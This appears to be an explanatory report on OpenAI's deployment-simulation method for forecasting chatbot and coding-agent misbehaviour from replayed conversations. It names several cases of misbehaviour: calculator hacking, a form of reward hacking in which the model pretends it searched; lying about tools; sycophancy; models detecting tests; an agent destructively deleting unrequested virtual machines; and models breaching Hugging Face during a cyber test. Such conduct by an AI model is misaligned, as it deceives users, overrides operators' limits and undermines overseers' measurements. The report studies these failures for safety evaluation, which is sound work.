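| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Knowingly presenting false information as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it missed a similar rise in emotional dependence. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

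Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not beat the simple guess that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual count:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of answers checked and K is the number flagged. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. Without the false-information category, its average would have been better. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its grader for that category is less precise.

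A guess of "no change" was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the simulation added errors of its own. The simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. The second result favours the simulation, because a guess of "no change" is bound to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in categories selected for changing that much. The developer also doesn't know in advance which categories those will be, though a guess of "no change" can never warn them about a new problem.

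### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce how the model runs in the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. In a perfect simulation, it would have misbehaved as often as it did in reality, but the largest errors remained, so most of them came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest forecast error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

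Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the answers and ChatGPT's own, which OpenAI has since fixed. While preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI repeated the check by having GPT-5.5 answer messages from its own past conversations. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour.

Changes in users' messages had only a small effect, which is encouraging, but the GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work as well for a model with very different abilities. Misbehaviour rates for the same model also often varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Using the most recent conversations might make the forecasts more accurate.

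OpenAI could not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much to compare its predictions fairly with real traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted 40% more forbidden sexual content than with GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI considered this rate low enough for release. It accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category without adjusting for the number of categories, so some of the smaller changes it reported may be due to chance.

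### A fault that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. It is an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. In GPT-5.1 it was more common than any other misaligned behaviour in the four releases.

OpenAI did not find calculator hacking through deployment simulation before releasing GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of the model, using older conversations, and concluded that it would have found the fault in time. The older conversations did not need to contain the fault, because GPT-5.1 produced it when answering the same messages.

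This is good evidence that replay can reveal an unexpected problem, but it is only one case, and the fault was common. It was also the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations from the period, so there was no other known kind to find. Their search of real GPT-5.4 traffic found nothing new. They estimated that it would have detected any new behaviour affecting at least about 3 in 100,000 answers, but this assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears ten times in the sample.

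That assumption may be optimistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of a similar monitor, which rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then gave the monitor examples it had previously rated 3. It still rated 95% of them at least 2, but gave fewer than half a 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many serious examples of a new problem.

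### The limits for rare faults

In these experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service with a billion messages a day could still give 5,000 bad answers a day. A larger simulation would measure rarer behaviours without exposing more users, but it would take more computing power and still miss faults that old messages do not trigger.

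Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate for this selection. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth testing. Angell and colleagues instead altered the model so that it misbehaves more often. But the altered model's bad answers need to resemble those the original model would give, in roughly the same proportions. If the altered model never produces one type of bad answer, the corrected estimate will leave that type out.

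Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how well existing methods do this. They generated 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. This gave them a billion replies in which to find real examples of simple behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. The 21 tasks involved behaviours that occurred between about once in 10 and once in 100,000 replies. If S is the set of replies that show the behaviour, the ideal method would produce each reply y in S with probability

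p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S)

where p(y) is the original model's probability of giving that reply and p(S) is its total probability of showing the behaviour.

No method was accurate while using few model runs. Writing a system prompt that encourages the behaviour took relatively few runs, but the results were not very realistic and hardly improved after about 100,000 runs. Training the model on real examples caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. However, finding one example of a one-in-100,000 behaviour takes 100,000 replies on average, and these methods are meant to avoid that much sampling. Xun and colleagues expect methods that fail on these simple tasks to struggle in more realistic settings too.

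### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. It often recognised the traditional tests by features such as exam-style questions.

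GPT-5.2 also said in its reasoning that it was being tested, and did so slightly less often in simulations (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests this is because real tools sometimes return errors, which make the model suspicious.

Tools are a bigger problem when the model is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could delete data or leak secrets during the test. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. To make them realistic, it gives that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of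 the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

OpenAI has used this version of the method to forecast how new models would behave as coding agents for its own staff. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. In one real case, a user allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran destructive cleanup commands on them. OpenAI did not publish figures showing how closely the forecast matched the monitoring results. Some of the replayed conversations came from staff already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast relied partly on live users.

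OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's simulated sessions and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such awareness. This exclusion could miss cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less revealing than its predecessor's. The reassuring results for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats may therefore not hold for newer agents.

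### Replay without private conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to share their chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat conversations also provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use. An outsider with access to the model could therefore have found the fault before release. For behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, prediction errors from the public data were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. About two-thirds of the conversations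 also contained no more than two user messages, so the data are poor evidence about long conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated test with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs the same way. An OpenAI model did the grading and may have favoured OpenAI's models, though Anthropic researchers had reported the Petri results. Sheahan and Carroll were unsure whether both methods measure serious misalignment or just general quality.

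### What only live users can show

Iterative deployment means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. Its supporters argue that real use reveals problems that laboratory testing cannot. Kevin Scott made this argument for the Bing preview, and OpenAI made it after the April 2025 update. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it is still refining "our evaluations, monitoring, and deployment practices as we learn from model behavior". Its internal use of Astra, for example, led to a new monitoring system for the public release.

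But the Astra example supports a weaker claim than the one about public releases, because OpenAI learned from its own staff. Some of its other safeguards followed an accident in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can learn a lot from practical experience without involving the public.

Deployment simulation weakens the argument further. Real users send messages that test writers would not think of, but the developer can replay those messages to a new model without exposing users to its answers. This can reveal many faults that appear in a single reply to an ordinary request, provided they are common enough and the grader can recognise them. However, people have to use a chatbot before there are any messages to replay.

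Replay is less reliable when a fault builds up over a conversation. Suppose an old model flattered users in 5% of its replies. A new one does so 10% of the time after a neutral reply, but 80% of the time after a flattering one. In a replay, the previous reply comes from the old model, so the new model flatters in 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.5% of cases. In a long live conversation, its own replies influence the next ones, and the rate f settles where

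f = 0.10 × (1 − f) + 0.80 × f

which gives 33%. Replay would correctly predict more flattery but greatly underestimate how much. The user may change too, by making bolder claims after each compliment.

Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns, but those experiments may not have included faults like this one. OpenAI also tests models in long conversations with simulated users who show signs of distress or dependence. These tests can reveal a fault that takes time to develop, but they are deliberately difficult, so they do not measure how often it would happen to real people.

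Past conversations also reveal little about how people will use new features. If a chatbot gains the ability to make purchases, old conversations contain few requests to buy anything and no record of how people react when it buys the wrong item. Testers can invent such requests, but they will miss some of the ways people use the feature. Habits also change without a new feature. A more capable model may attract harder tasks, and publicity can prompt questions that hardly anyone had asked before, as it did with Google's answer about eating rocks.

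Replaying past conversations can't reveal slow effects on people, because no one receives the new answers. Researchers can count replies that encourage dependence, but they can't see whether someone becomes lonelier after a month of them. They can study this before a general release with volunteers who know the risks and answer regular surveys. Rare or very slow effects would still require monitoring after release.

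Attackers also adapt to each new model. Most messages in past conversations are not attacks, and attacks that worked on the previous model may fail on the new one. Red-teamers can look for new weaknesses before release, and OpenAI now uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that learns from experience. But thousands of users who share their successful attacks may find weaknesses that both missed.

The case for iterative deployment is therefore strongest for problems that depend on how people react to a new model, and weak for faults that the developer could have found by replaying users' old messages.

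### Would replay have caught the flattering update?

Replaying past conversations would probably have revealed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update if the company had told the grader to look for it. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published such a replay. The flattery was common and visible in single replies, so replaying a few hundred messages through each version could have been enough.

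Without that instruction, the answer is much less certain. Even in 2026, the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked did not include sycophancy. The closest were encouraging delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, neither of which covers praise for a "soggy cereal cafe". The automated search for new faults might have flagged the pattern or classified the compliments as ordinary friendliness. The simulation would also have needed to include what ChatGPT had stored about each user, since OpenAI suspected that memory contributed to the problem.

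Replay would have had one clear advantage over the A/B test, because it would have measured the replies without asking whether people enjoyed them. But OpenAI's managers would still have had to give a measured increase in flattery more weight than the evidence that users liked the new version.
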